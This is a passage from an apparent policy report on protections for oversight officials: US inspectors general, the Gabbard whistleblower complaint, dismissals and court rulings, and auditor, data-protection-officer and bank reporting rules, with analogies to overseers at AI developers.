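Christopher Fox, a former aide in Gabbard's office, was sworn in as IG on 16 October 2025 and learned of the complaint the next day. He explained the delay in a letter to the committees in February 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* lists his reasons as the complexity of the classified material, the government shutdown that began in October and the change of IG. Fox also relayed Gabbard's explanation that her acting general counsel, Charles Newman, had never told her she still had to provide instructions.

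The shutdown and the handover cannot explain the time that passed between June and September, but the sensitivity of the material may explain some of it. Fox called the intelligence report the "most sensitive to date" in any urgent-concern complaint, according to KRDO, and wrote that officials would normally describe such a report only orally, to a few congressional leaders. That sensitivity is a reason to be careful about who reads the material and where, but arranging this should not take eight months.

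Gabbard's explanation, if accurate, points to a flaw in the procedure. The complaint accused both Gabbard and her legal office, yet that office had to remind her that she owed the complainant instructions. A busy lawyer could have innocently forgotten to remind her, but nobody outside the office was responsible for checking.

#### How Congress saw it

Gabbard gave her approval on 30 January 2026, and officials began hand-delivering the complaint to the "Gang of Eight" on 2 February. These are the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, plus the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. They could read the heavily redacted copies but had to return them without taking notes.

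Sharing a secret with eight people is safer than sharing it with two full committees, and the executive may be more willing to share it. But readers who cannot take notes or discuss a complaint freely with colleagues will find it hard to investigate. In this case, some of them asked for the main evidence, the intelligence report behind the complaint. Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege, which protects certain confidential communications of the president and senior advisers.

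In a letter of 24 February released by Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, called this use of the privilege unprecedented. Press reports had said that the intelligence concerned a conversation about Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. Warner and Himes could not confirm this, but they argued that if it was true, the privilege could not apply, because Kushner was not a senior official. They asked who had asserted the privilege, when and on what basis.

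A small group of readers therefore needs to see the evidence as well as the complaint. Similarly, a regulator's experts would need to read a model's answers about a pathogen, not only an overseer's description of them.

#### What each side says

Gabbard called the accusation that she had hidden the complaint "a blatant lie". She pointed out that neither Johnson nor Fox had found it credible, and blamed the complainant for putting secrets in the text instead of referring to them. She says in the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint* that this is why the IG had to keep it in a safe. Fox also thought the complaint was not urgent, but deferred to Johnson's decision and sent it to Congress, as PBS News' *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard* reported.

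Warner complained that the Gang of Eight had needed "six months of negotiation" to see the complaint, according to The Republic. Bakaj, who had represented the 2019 complainant and now represented this one, told reporters that nothing justified keeping it from Congress since the spring. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard’s hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* described Kirk as a "mole" and credited front-page articles with forcing the complaint's release. The published dates don't quite support this, since Gabbard's approval seems to have come just before the first article. However, reporters may already have been asking questions.

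Johnson's finding is the strongest point in Gabbard's favour, because Johnson was already acting IG under President Biden and had no obvious reason to protect her. But the finding covers only the allegation about distribution. Johnson could not assess the allegation about the lawyers, which is different from disbelieving it. A weak complaint also would not excuse the delay, because the procedure allows employees to go to the committees even when the IG does not believe them.

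Gabbard is partly right about the secrets in the text, because a complaint that cites a secret report by its number can circulate much more freely than one that quotes it. But she leaves out the one-page version from April, which by the lawyers' description did roughly what she recommends. The two accounts are consistent if the client added the sensitive details in May. The short version could have gone to the committees first, with the details to follow once everyone had agreed on how to handle them.

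On 3 February the complainant gave formal notice of plans to contact the committees. Three weeks later Warner and Himes wrote that Gabbard had still not provided instructions, more than eight months after the first request. She left office in June (Bolt, 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI*), and Jay Clayton now holds the post. By early December 2026 his office had not announced that the complainant had received instructions or that the Gang of Eight had received the intelligence report.

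### How the two complaints compare

The 2022 amendment seems to have secured the IG's authority to decide whether a complaint is urgent. In 2019 the Justice Department's lawyers overruled Atkinson. In 2026 Johnson's decision stood, although her successor disagreed with it and Gabbard rejected the complaint. But that authority matters less if someone else controls delivery to Congress. The 2019 complaint became public about six weeks after the IG received it, while the later one took more than eight months to reach eight members of Congress.

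In both cases the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) was either the accused or someone who worked for the accused. Maguire was not the subject of the complaint. He withheld it on legal advice but did not stop Atkinson from telling the committees about the dispute. Gabbard was the subject of the complaint in her case, and the complainant needed instructions from her before going to Congress. A simple fix would be to let the inspector general (IG) give the instructions if the DNI has not done so within, say, seven days. The IG already handles classified reports to the same committees and could arrange a secure room. At an AI developer, the overseer and the outside recipient could agree on a secure method before any dispute arises, so nobody would have to ask an accused executive for one.

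Lawmakers learned of both complaints before they saw the contents, but the news had much less effect the second time. Atkinson, an independent official, notified the committees that he had found a complaint urgent and credible and that the DNI was refusing to forward it. The chairman who received the notice could issue a subpoena and wanted to. If Warner's figure of six months is right, the Gang of Eight knew about the Gabbard complaint by about August 2025. By then the IG had discounted half of it, and Warner and Himes, who pressed hardest, were in the minority in their respective chambers.

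## How inspectors general have been dismissed, replaced and starved of funds

The law allowed President Trump to dismiss Michael Atkinson months after Atkinson told Congress about the 2019 complaint. A president can remove an inspector general (IG) for almost any reason, as long as he first gives Congress notice and an explanation. Since January 2025, Trump has usually dismissed IGs without giving either.

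### What the president must tell Congress

The 1978 Act let the president dismiss an IG at will but required him to explain the dismissal to both houses of Congress. It set no deadline for the explanation and did not specify what it had to contain. When Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, he dismissed every serving IG. Members of Congress objected, and his administration answered that he wanted to choose his own people. He later rehired five of the dismissed IGs.

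A 2008 law requires the president to write to both houses of Congress at least 30 days before an IG's dismissal takes effect. This gives committees time to ask questions and the IG time to finish a report or hand over an investigation. But a president could still give an empty reason. Trump removed or replaced five IGs in 2020, some of them acting. His letter about Atkinson said he no longer had full confidence in him and gave no details. He also put Atkinson on leave immediately, so Atkinson could not use the 30 days.

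Eight senators from both parties wrote to Trump that Congress had meant inspectors general to be removed only for "clear evidence of wrongdoing or failure to perform the duties" of the office. *Former Inspectors General Call on Congress to Pass Overdue Reforms*, a letter published by POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight, asked Congress to write that standard into law.

Congress chose a weaker rule, which since 2022 has required the president to give a "substantive rationale" for removing an inspector general (IG), with detailed reasons specific to the case. The law also restricts putting an IG on leave during the 30-day notice period before removal. It generally requires an acting IG to come from an IG's office, so a president generally can't give the job to an official of the agency under review.

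The 2022 law requires the president to notify Congress before dismissing an IG, but it does not give IGs for-cause protection. If an audit embarrassed the defense secretary, for example, the president could write to Congress that the audit was unfair, explain why at length, wait 30 days and dismiss the Defense Department's IG. A court could check only whether the letter arrived in time and was detailed enough. With for-cause protection, the IG could ask the court to decide whether a critical audit counts as misconduct or neglect of duty, and would probably win. The notice rule leaves it to Congress to object, for example by holding hearings or refusing to confirm a successor.

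The Postal Service's IG already has the stronger protection. The service's governors appoint the IG for seven years and may dismiss the IG only for cause.

### The dismissals of January 2025

Late on Friday 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed 17 IGs. Pasternak, of the campaign group Public Citizen, reproduces the two-sentence email that Sergio Gor, the White House director of personnel, sent to each of them. It cited "changing priorities" and dismissed them with immediate effect. The agencies then cut off the IGs' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that followed, *Storch v. Hegseth*.

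The only comparable dismissals were Reagan's in 1981, although Trump called his own "a very common thing to do". Presidents Obama and Biden had each removed one IG, both times citing the IG's conduct. Trump also said of the 17, "I don't know them" and "They're not my people". Government Executive (2025) reported that the White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". The 2022 law required the White House to put any evidence of partisanship in a letter to Congress, but it sent no letter. Senators asked Trump to supply the missing notice and reasons "immediately". Eight months later he had not replied, according to CBS News.

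Eight of the 17 sued on 12 February. They had overseen the Departments of Defense, State, Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Agriculture, Education and Labor, and the Small Business Administration. They asked Judge Ana Reyes to declare the dismissals legally ineffective, let them return to work and award back pay. A group of senators filed a brief supporting them. Florida and Tennessee supported the government, as did Eric Soskin, who had been dismissed as the Transportation Department's IG at the same time.

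On 24 September 2025, Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, since he had neither notified Congress nor given any rationale. She wrote that the eight IGs had "deserved better from their government", but she refused to reinstate them. A court normally orders someone's return to a job only to prevent irreparable harm, which money cannot make good later. Reyes decided that losing the chance to serve out a 30-day notice period did not qualify. She also pointed out that if she reinstated them, Trump could send the notice, wait 30 days and lawfully dismiss them again.

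Her reasoning seems right about what the eight IGs had lost. But the notice mainly benefits Congress, which lost its chance to question the dismissals before they took effect and was not a party to the case. The ruling could also make the rule cheap to break. If the court eventually measures each IG's loss by the missing 30 days, skipping the notice would cost only about a month's salary per IG.

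Reyes postponed the question of back pay because the Supreme Court was about to consider a president's power to dismiss other officials. She described the precedents that limit this power as "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice", according to Law & Crime. She also left open whether the notice rule is constitutional, and Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as assuming so only for the sake of argument. In July 2026, after the Supreme Court had ruled, she told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The docket showed no appeal by then.

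The Senate could have enforced the rule itself by refusing to confirm any replacements until Trump sent his reasons. Instead, it confirmed a new IG for Veterans Affairs in the summer of 2025, while the dismissed one was still asking Reyes to reinstate him.

### Dismissals that followed a critical report

The January dismissals were too sweeping to be a response to any particular audit, but some later ones look more like retaliation. On 10 February 2025, the office of Paul Martin, IG of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), published a warning about $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid that the agency had committed but not yet paid out. The office said that a funding freeze and staff cuts had undermined checks on who received the money. Trump dismissed Martin the next day.

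In October, a few weeks after Reyes's ruling, Trump dismissed Parisa Salehi, the IG of the Export-Import Bank, again without giving proper notice or a reason. In early November he dismissed Joe Allen, the acting IG at the agency that regulates housing finance. Press reports cited by Pasternak say that Allen had given prosecutors information about mortgage fraud accusations against Trump's opponents, and was preparing to tell Congress that his agency was not cooperating. René Rocque had written to Congress with a similar complaint about the Department of Education shortly before Trump replaced her.

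Pasternak counts 21 dismissals between January 2025 and March 2026. Three of the dismissed IGs had just criticised the agencies they oversaw or were about to, and the administration gave no detailed reason that would rule out retaliation. Public Citizen opposes the administration, and timing alone cannot prove a motive, but these dismissals should worry any IG considering a seven-day letter.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for stronger protection

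The Supreme Court has made it much harder to enact for-cause protection, which would seem to be the obvious remedy. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, it struck down a law that let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for cause. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to a single president, so officials who use part of that power must answer to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss them at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld this protection for FTC members.

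On the same day, the Court upheld for-cause protection for Federal Reserve governors, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". Inspectors general can hardly make that argument, because presidents or agency heads have always been able to remove nearly all of them at will.

Inspectors general could argue instead that their work differs from the FTC's. The commission issues binding regulations, decides cases and sues companies in the name of the United States, while an IG mostly writes reports about the government. But IGs also subpoena companies' records and investigate crimes, and a court could easily treat that as executive power. The justices declined to define the limits of executive power.

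The decision also left open how far Congress may protect inferior officers, who work under the supervision of someone the president appoints, from dismissal. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that when Congress lets a department head appoint such an officer, it can also restrict the officer's dismissal. Two district judges have applied that principle since *Slaughter*. In the first case, Judge Michael Nachmanoff rejected the government's claim that the Constitution forbids protecting officials like Mary Comans, the former chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*).

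The second case, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026), came in October and concerned the dismissal of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom officials had removed by an email citing the president's constitutional powers. Judge Furman held that such dismissals violate both the separation of powers and civil service law (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026).

These rulings could help the roughly half of IGs whom agency heads appoint. They are less useful to the IGs of the large departments, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Baker and colleagues defend job protection for inferior officers because a superior can always overrule them, which keeps the president in control. But an agency head generally cannot stop an IG's audit, so the independence that makes an IG useful also weakens the legal case for protecting the IG's job.

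A rule that let presidents dismiss the main inspectors general only for cause would probably fail in court, although nobody will know until Congress passes one. The notice rule has a better chance, because it still lets a president dismiss any inspector general after writing a letter and waiting 30 days.

### Vacancies, acting heads and political appointees

A president can also weaken an IG's office by leaving the top job empty. In October 2025 more than 75% of the IG posts that the president fills were vacant. In August 2026 the State Department, the EPA and USAID still had no confirmed IG, according to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, an investigation based partly on interviews with 11 current and former staff.

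An acting IG has the same legal powers as a confirmed one but less job security. The president can name a different acting IG at any time, and an acting IG who wants the permanent job needs the president's nomination. A senior official told NOTUS anonymously that acting heads who had come up through the career service were "scared to death to do anything". The official may have been exaggerating, but the fear is understandable after what happened to Rocque and Allen.

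Brian Harrison, the acting inspector general (IG) for housing, told staff in a recorded meeting that Congress had wanted IGs to be "the strong right arm of the secretary". A Senate committee did use that phrase about IGs in 1978, but it added that an IG must stay independent enough to report to Congress. Harrison instead said that the purpose of independence was to reduce friction with the secretary.

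Appointing a political ally as IG can do more damage than leaving the post empty. Government Executive found that six of the eight IGs Trump had appointed by January 2026 had held political or policy jobs in his administrations. Pasternak says at least three had worked for the head of the agency they now oversee. Christopher Fox, who handled the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, had been one of her aides. John Walk advised the secretary of agriculture until January 2026, when he became the department's IG.

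An IG has to decide whether to investigate the agency's head, and people find that harder when the head is a former boss. Former insiders do know how an agency works, though, and the Senate confirmed those who became IGs. A White House spokesperson called the new IGs "highly-qualified and accomplished individuals".

Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, became the Labor Department's inspector general. Two people told NOTUS that he dismissed his office's head of investigations almost as soon as he arrived. That official had been leading an inquiry into allegations about the labor secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, who had served in Congress with D'Esposito. Chavez-DeRemer has since stepped down, and by late August his office had not published the inquiry's findings. That month, D'Esposito appeared with Trump at a campaign event and told voters they had "no choice" but to vote Republican.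 His office did not respond to NOTUS's request for comment.

### The Veterans Affairs office

The fullest account of how a new IG can change an office concerns the Department of Veterans Affairs. Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the department's secretary, Doug Collins, until July 2025 and became its IG the next month. NOTUS interviewed Mason and her staff, and they agree on many of the facts.

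Mason's office used to issue public alerts when it found something too worrying to hold for a full report. Collins's office complained that the alerts distracted senior staff, and Mason abolished them. She confirmed this and said the alerts were burdensome and had little effect. The office also used to give congressional committees a week's notice of important reports and offer to brief them. Mason now briefs them only when a report comes out, and only if they ask. Staff said Collins had requested this change too.

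Mason also delayed reports on the department's troubled electronic health records and limited what her office published about staff shortages. She told NOTUS that she was waiting for the department to outline its workforce plans more clearly, and that medical staff who described shortages were giving their "perception", which amounted to "hearsay". She cut sections on the loss of primary care doctors from at least one draft. Employees thought the sections belonged in the report, but Mason told them the subject was outside its scope.

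Mason says her office is still independent. Collins raises concerns with her and she passes them on to staff, but she alone makes the final decision. She also says that she works "for the president of the United States" and that the job is "not about 'gotcha' with the department".

Parts of this are reasonable, since answering a public alert takes up managers' time, auditors do sometimes stray beyond their subject, and every IG has to decide what to publish. But auditors are supposed to check what staff tell them against records rather than leave it out as hearsay. An IG who waits for the department's own plans before discussing shortages also lets the department influence when the public hears about them. Nearly all the changes Mason confirmed reduce or delay what outsiders learn, and at least one followed a complaint from the secretary's office.

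Most of these changes probably do not break the Inspector General Act. The Act requires semiannual reports and seven-day letters, but not alerts or advance briefings, and it lets the IG judge which problems are serious. An AI developer could similarly appoint the chief executive's former adviser as its head of internal audit, and outsiders might then hear very little even if the company followed every reporting rule.

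### Fewer staff and less money

IG offices also have fewer people. Pasternak compares their staff in 2024 and 2026, using federal personnel data.

| IG's office | Staff in 2024 | Staff in 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 224 | 156 | 30% |
| Labor | 315 | 258 | 18% |
| Veterans Affairs | 1,179 | 990 | 16% |
| Defense | 1,874 | 1,616 | 14% |
| Health and Human Services | 1,544 | 1,359 | 12% |
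| Homeland Security | 795 | 700 | 12% |

Staffing across all IG offices fell by about 12%, through early retirements, unfilled departures and some dismissals. The administration was cutting staff throughout the government, so the figures do not prove that it singled out the IGs. Whatever the reason, an office that loses a third of its staff has to drop some of its audits.

Output has also fallen. NOTUS cites an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan nonprofit, which found that IGs in cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. These numbers are approximate. The Partnership says in *Oversight diminished* (2026) that it revised its analysis in August because government shutdowns had delayed some reports and it had been advised on a better way to count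 audits at Veterans Affairs. The counts also don't show whether the missing audits were important.

*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in 2025 the administration also held back money from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. The council coordinates the IGs' work and investigates complaints against them. Pasternak describes the hold as an attempt to shut the council down completely. The council survived, and by July 2026 its chair was Cheryl Mason.

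Some House Republicans want to abolish the council. CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), signed by a group of nonprofits, objects to a bill that would do so. According to NOTUS, the bill would give some of the council's duties to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that manages federal spending. Fifteen former inspectors general (IGs) also oppose the bill, and POGO's *Former IGs to Congress* says it would concentrate control of federal oversight in the president's own office. If OMB took over complaints against IGs, a president under investigation by an IG could have subordinates investigate that IG.

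### When the inspector general is the problem

The bill's supporters have a real grievance, because the council has been slow to deal with IGs who behave badly. Its Integrity Committee, made up mostly of IGs, handles the complaints. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that the committee received 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025. It reviewed 460 cases and completed 15 investigation reports, or about three a year. Many of the complaints may have been trivial or outside its remit, but according to Newhouse, the committee missed its timelines in 76% of cases.

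In 2024, after more than three years, the Integrity Committee found that Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security IG, had abused his authority. Its findings centred on an outside investigation that had cost about $1.4 million of public money. President Biden left Cuffari in the job despite the findings.

Biden could legally have removed Cuffari by giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, most of which the committee had already set out. The obstacle was more likely political. After Trump's dismissals in 2020, any president who removed an IG could expect to be accused of retaliation, which gives even a bad IG some protection. Trump then kept Cuffari in January 2025 while dismissing 17 others, none of whom, by Pasternak's account, faced an allegation of misconduct or poor performance. Yet in 2026 Cuffari publicly accused the department of obstructing him, so an IG with a poor record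 may still be willing to challenge an agency.

Investigations sometimes end with a resignation. The Washington Examiner's *Who watches the watchdogs?* reports that Gail Ennis, the Social Security Administration's IG, resigned in May 2024 during a long inquiry into her office. Andy Biggs, a Republican congressman, said at the time that the more he learned about the committee, the more concerned he was about how it worked.

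In Brookings' *Who is watching the watchdogs*, a former IG says that most colleagues did the job very well, but a few lacked the skills or the temperament, and others became less willing over time to make hard decisions. The last group is the hardest to deal with, because an IG who stops asking awkward questions may break no rule and gives agency leaders no reason to complain.

### The reforms proposed in 2026

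Eichenthal and colleagues published a list of safeguards in May 2026, a few weeks before *Slaughter*. They want IGs and their chief deputies to serve fixed terms that do not coincide with those of the officials who appoint them. They also propose protection from removal without cause, a legal ban on retaliation, legislative confirmation for both posts, automatic succession by the deputy, and protected budgets. The list covers state and local IGs as well as federal ones, and *Slaughter* does not limit what states can do.

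For-cause protection is the reform that would help most with dismissals like those of 2025. If Trump had needed a good reason to dismiss the eight inspectors general, Reyes might have reinstated them, because Trump could not have just dismissed them again a month later. It is also the reform that *Slaughter* threatens most. For-cause protection could keep someone like Cuffari in office longer, though a finding of abuse of authority would normally count as cause. It would do more to protect an IG who is merely timid or slow, since poor judgement is hard to prove in court.

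A fixed term deals better with a timid IG, because the job ends without anyone having to prove grounds for removal. But a fixed term alone gives little protection, since the president can still dismiss the IG before it ends, as happened to FTC members who had fixed terms. Fixed terms would also create more vacancies if the president is slow to nominate successors.

Automatic succession by a confirmed deputy would reduce the harm from those vacancies. It is on firmer constitutional ground because Congress can require Senate confirmation for inferior officers, according to the Congressional Research Service. A president would gain less from dismissing an IG if the Senate had already approved the replacement. But the president could dismiss the deputy as well, and a Senate that confirms the president's allies as IGs would probably confirm them as deputies. The reform therefore works best if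 the IG and the deputy are appointed under different presidents.

Congress could use its power over spending to protect inspectors general's budgets. Eichenthal and colleagues would forbid "punitive" cuts, but officials rarely admit that a cut is a punishment, and an across-the-board cut can still do serious harm. A minimum budget would be easier to enforce than a test of motive. It would also need a requirement that the White House release the money, because the joint council lost access to its funds when they were withheld. Even a fully funded office can lose staff through early retirement or a hiring freeze.

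Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* calls for stronger protections for IGs, then raises the more radical option in its title. Congress could then appoint IGs, and a president could not dismiss them. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so IGs might have to give up their criminal investigations. They would also work from outside the agencies they oversee, whereas an IG inside an agency starts with a legal right to all its records. GAO already works for Congress, and one of its employees told NOTUS that it had not started a couple of projects in 2025 because they "were not going to go anywhere".

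Former leaders of the joint council proposed their own reforms in September 2026, as Newhouse reported in *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (2026). Any of these changes would require a new law, which the president might veto, and Congress has not enforced the existing notice rule.

*Slaughter* limits how Congress may protect executive branch officials and does not apply to private companies. A frontier developer could sign a contract guaranteeing its overseers fixed terms, a budget and protection from dismissal without cause, much as Caputo recommends. The company would have to agree to this or be required to by law, and someone outside the company would need to be able to enforce the contract if the directors ignored it.

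## Overseers in private companies who answer to a regulator

Auditors, data protection officers and bank compliance staff check on private companies, and the law links each of them to a regulator. An auditor must sometimes report the company that pays it. A data protection officer may contact the regulator but does not have to report anything unprompted. A bank's compliance staff mostly report customers.

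### Auditors who must report their clients

Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, covers the accounting firms that audit public companies. These firms are outsiders, but they are under some of the same pressure as an internal overseer because their client pays them. The regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. The U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1* sets out the sequence:

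1. An auditor who sees signs of an illegal act works out whether one has probably occurred and how it would affect the company's accounts.
2. The auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
3. The auditor then watches what the company does. It must report its conclusions to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, neither managers nor directors have put matters right in good time, and this failure is likely to make the auditor resign or depart from its standard audit report.
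4. The company has one business day after the board receives that report to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If no copy arrives in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may resign instead, but it must still send the report.

If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by Tuesday. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so by Wednesday. A seven-day letter from an inspector general can take a week and always passes through the agency head.

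A missing copy of the notice is enough to trigger the auditor's own duty, so the auditor does not have to investigate whether the directors have told the SEC or take their word for it. Directors also have a reason to report first, since they can then describe the problem themselves.

The auditor is not liable in private lawsuits for what it writes in a report to the SEC under these rules. If the auditor wilfully fails to report, the SEC can fine it and anyone else who caused the failure.

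The company's notice names the company and the auditor, and gives the date and a summary of the auditor's report. According to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, these notices are not public and are exempt from freedom of information requests to the same extent as the commission's investigative records. The SEC can still share them with other law enforcement agencies.

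#### How often auditors and companies report

*Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found six reports by mid-December 1999, almost four years after the rule took effect. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) found 23 more by 15 May 2003, for a total of 29. The SEC has since put the average at about five a year over 29 years. It let its paperwork approval for the rule lapse in 2021 because a federal agency does not need approval to collect fewer than ten reports a year.

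Most of the few reports that did arrive were useful. The SEC told GAO that it investigated all 29. By May 2003 it had taken action against eight of the companies and was still investigating ten others. It closed the other 11 cases without formal action, for reasons such as the company going out of business or correcting the problem to the SEC's satisfaction.

The accounting profession's main explanation for the low numbers is that managers or directors usually act once an auditor tells them about an illegal act. The SEC also believes the rule gives auditors more leverage over management. This is plausible, since a company can avoid a report by fixing the problem. But the official count includes only cases that led to a report, so it can't show how many companies gave in earlier, or how many auditors persuaded themselves that a weak response was good enough.

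By May 2003, the SEC had received 29 reports and brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report. Six of the cases had been settled, five with suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC. The SEC can bring such cases only if it learns of the problem another way, so the number of missed reports was probably higher. In one year around then, it handled roughly 600 enforcement cases, about 23% of which involved accounting or auditing. Many of those would not have met the conditions in Section 10A, but the comparison suggests that the SEC rarely learned of accounting problems through these reports.

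An auditor may also be able to avoid the duty by resigning early. The law covers an auditor that resigns after the company misses its deadline, but one that resigns before reaching a formal conclusion may never have to report. Other disclosure rules partly close this gap by requiring a public company to announce a change of auditor and any recent disagreement with the old one. SEC staff told GAO that they checked these announcements for missed reports, but there were about 2,800 in fiscal year 2002, so an auditor that resigned early could still be hard to spot.

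### Data protection officers

A data protection officer advises an organisation on data protection law and monitors whether it complies. The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor. An officer who is an employee resembles the internal overseer at an AI developer much more than an auditor does. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires public bodies to have a data protection officer, along with companies whose core business involves regularly monitoring people on a large scale or handling large amounts of sensitive data such as health records.

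Article 38 requires the organisation to involve the officer in all data protection matters and to give the officer resources and access to personal data. Nobody may instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and has a duty of confidentiality.

Article 39 requires the officer to cooperate with the data protection authority, act as its contact point and consult it "where appropriate" on any other matter. The organisation must also give the authority the officer's contact details. European regulators explained in 2017 guidelines that the officer's duty of confidentiality does not prevent them from asking the authority for advice.

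But neither article requires an officer to report a violation. If personal data leaks, another part of the regulation generally requires the organisation, rather than the officer, to notify the authority within 72 hours. An officer who thinks the managers are wrong to say nothing can decide whether to call the regulator. This discretion lets the officer settle most problems quietly, but it also makes a call look like a personal choice. Unlike an auditor facing an angry client, the officer usually can't say that the law left no alternative.

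#### What the Court of Justice decided

In two rulings, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained how far the ban on dismissal goes. The first case, *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), concerned a German company's head of legal affairs, who became its data protection officer in February 2018. That July the company gave her notice, saying that it was reorganising and would outsource both jobs. German law allowed an employer to dismiss a data protection officer only for "just cause", even if the dismissal had nothing to do with data protection, and the lower courts ruled in her favour. Germany's highest labour court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law permitted this much protection.

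The Court of Justice answered that it did. The EU rule prohibits only dismissals and penalties connected with the officer's work. Member states may give officers more protection, but may not force an employer to keep an officer who is no longer qualified or does not do the job properly.

The German rule is valuable in cases like this one, where a reorganisation may be genuine or a pretext for removing a critic. Under the EU rule alone, the officer would have to show a connection with her work. An AI developer could likewise close its oversight team as part of a restructuring, and if the team's contract prohibited only retaliation, the team would have to prove that the closure was retaliatory, which would be very hard.

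The second case, *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), was about conflicts of interest. FC was the data protection officer for several companies in a group and also chaired one company's works council, the elected body that represents its employees. The companies dismissed him as officer in December 2017 at the request of a state data protection regulator. He sued to keep the post.

The Court held that an officer may have other duties, but not ones that involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer has to review those decisions independently. National courts must judge each case on its facts. The Court also held that job protection must not keep an officer in the post if a conflict of interest makes independent work impossible. *Can a works council chair also be the data protection officer?* (Ius Laboris, 2023) reported that the German labour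 court then ruled the two posts incompatible. Job protection should therefore come with a ban on conflicting duties, since protection alone could keep an overseer in the post while they are checking their own decisions.

#### What happens in practice

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities examined how well organisations follow these rules. The European Data Protection Board's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) collects the results. In the median country, about 14% of respondents said their officer received instructions on how to do the job, which the regulation forbids. Almost 17% of respondents did not expect the officer to report to top management, and about a fifth gave the officer a part in decisions on data processing, the conflict that the Court had warned about. Fewer than half of the officers with a budget controlled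 it.

Few respondents reported dismissals or penalties, from none to 4.35% depending on the country. However, most respondents answered on behalf of their organisations, which had little reason to admit to breaking the law, so the low figures are weak evidence that officers are safe. The admissions about instructions and missing reports are more convincing because they count against the organisations that made them.

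Germany may now require fewer companies to appoint data protection officers. *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (de lege data, December 2026) criticised the interior ministry for striking out the duty to appoint them. German law requires more companies to have an officer than EU law does, and Germany can abolish only that additional duty. German law also gives officers strong protection against dismissal, but in private companies this applies only where an officer is mandatory. An officer in a company that no longer had to have one would keep only the weaker EU protection, and the company could presumably abolish the post.

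### Banks' suspicious activity reports

A US bank must generally send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money connected with a crime. Typically, software flags an unusual pattern, such as a small shop depositing far more cash than it could earn, and an analyst examines the account. Compliance staff then decide whether to file. The deadline is 30 days after the bank spots the problem, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

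The bank and its staff may not tell the people involved that a report exists, and anyone who tells them can face criminal charges. The secrecy prevents suspects from moving their money or destroying records, and makes it harder for them to retaliate against the employee who noticed. A separate rule protects the bank and its staff from civil liability for reporting, so a customer who finds out is unlikely to win a lawsuit.

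A bank must also report a suspected crime by an insider, whatever the amount, and it normally tells its board about the reports it files. If the suspect is a director or senior executive, the bank must inform the other directors but not the suspect. An AI developer could use the same rule when an overseer's report concerns the chief executive, who may also sit on the board.

#### Why banks report too much

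Banks and other financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day. Three years earlier, they filed 4.3 million (FinCEN, *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). The ten largest filers sent about 45% of the reports in fiscal year 2024, an average of more than 200,000 each (FinCEN, *Year in Review for FY 2024*).

Banks file some of these reports defensively, because missing a money launderer may lead to a huge fine, while an unnecessary report takes little more than an analyst's time. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, nearly all on TD Bank, which had failed to monitor and report a large number of suspicious transactions. Immunity and secrecy encourage people to report, but they also remove two reasons to hesitate, since the customer can't sue successfully and will probably never know about the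 report.

In 2007 the economist Előd Takáts modelled how fines for missed cases can lead banks to "cry wolf". In his model, as the fines rise, banks also report transactions that hardly worry them, and officials find it harder to tell which reports matter. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

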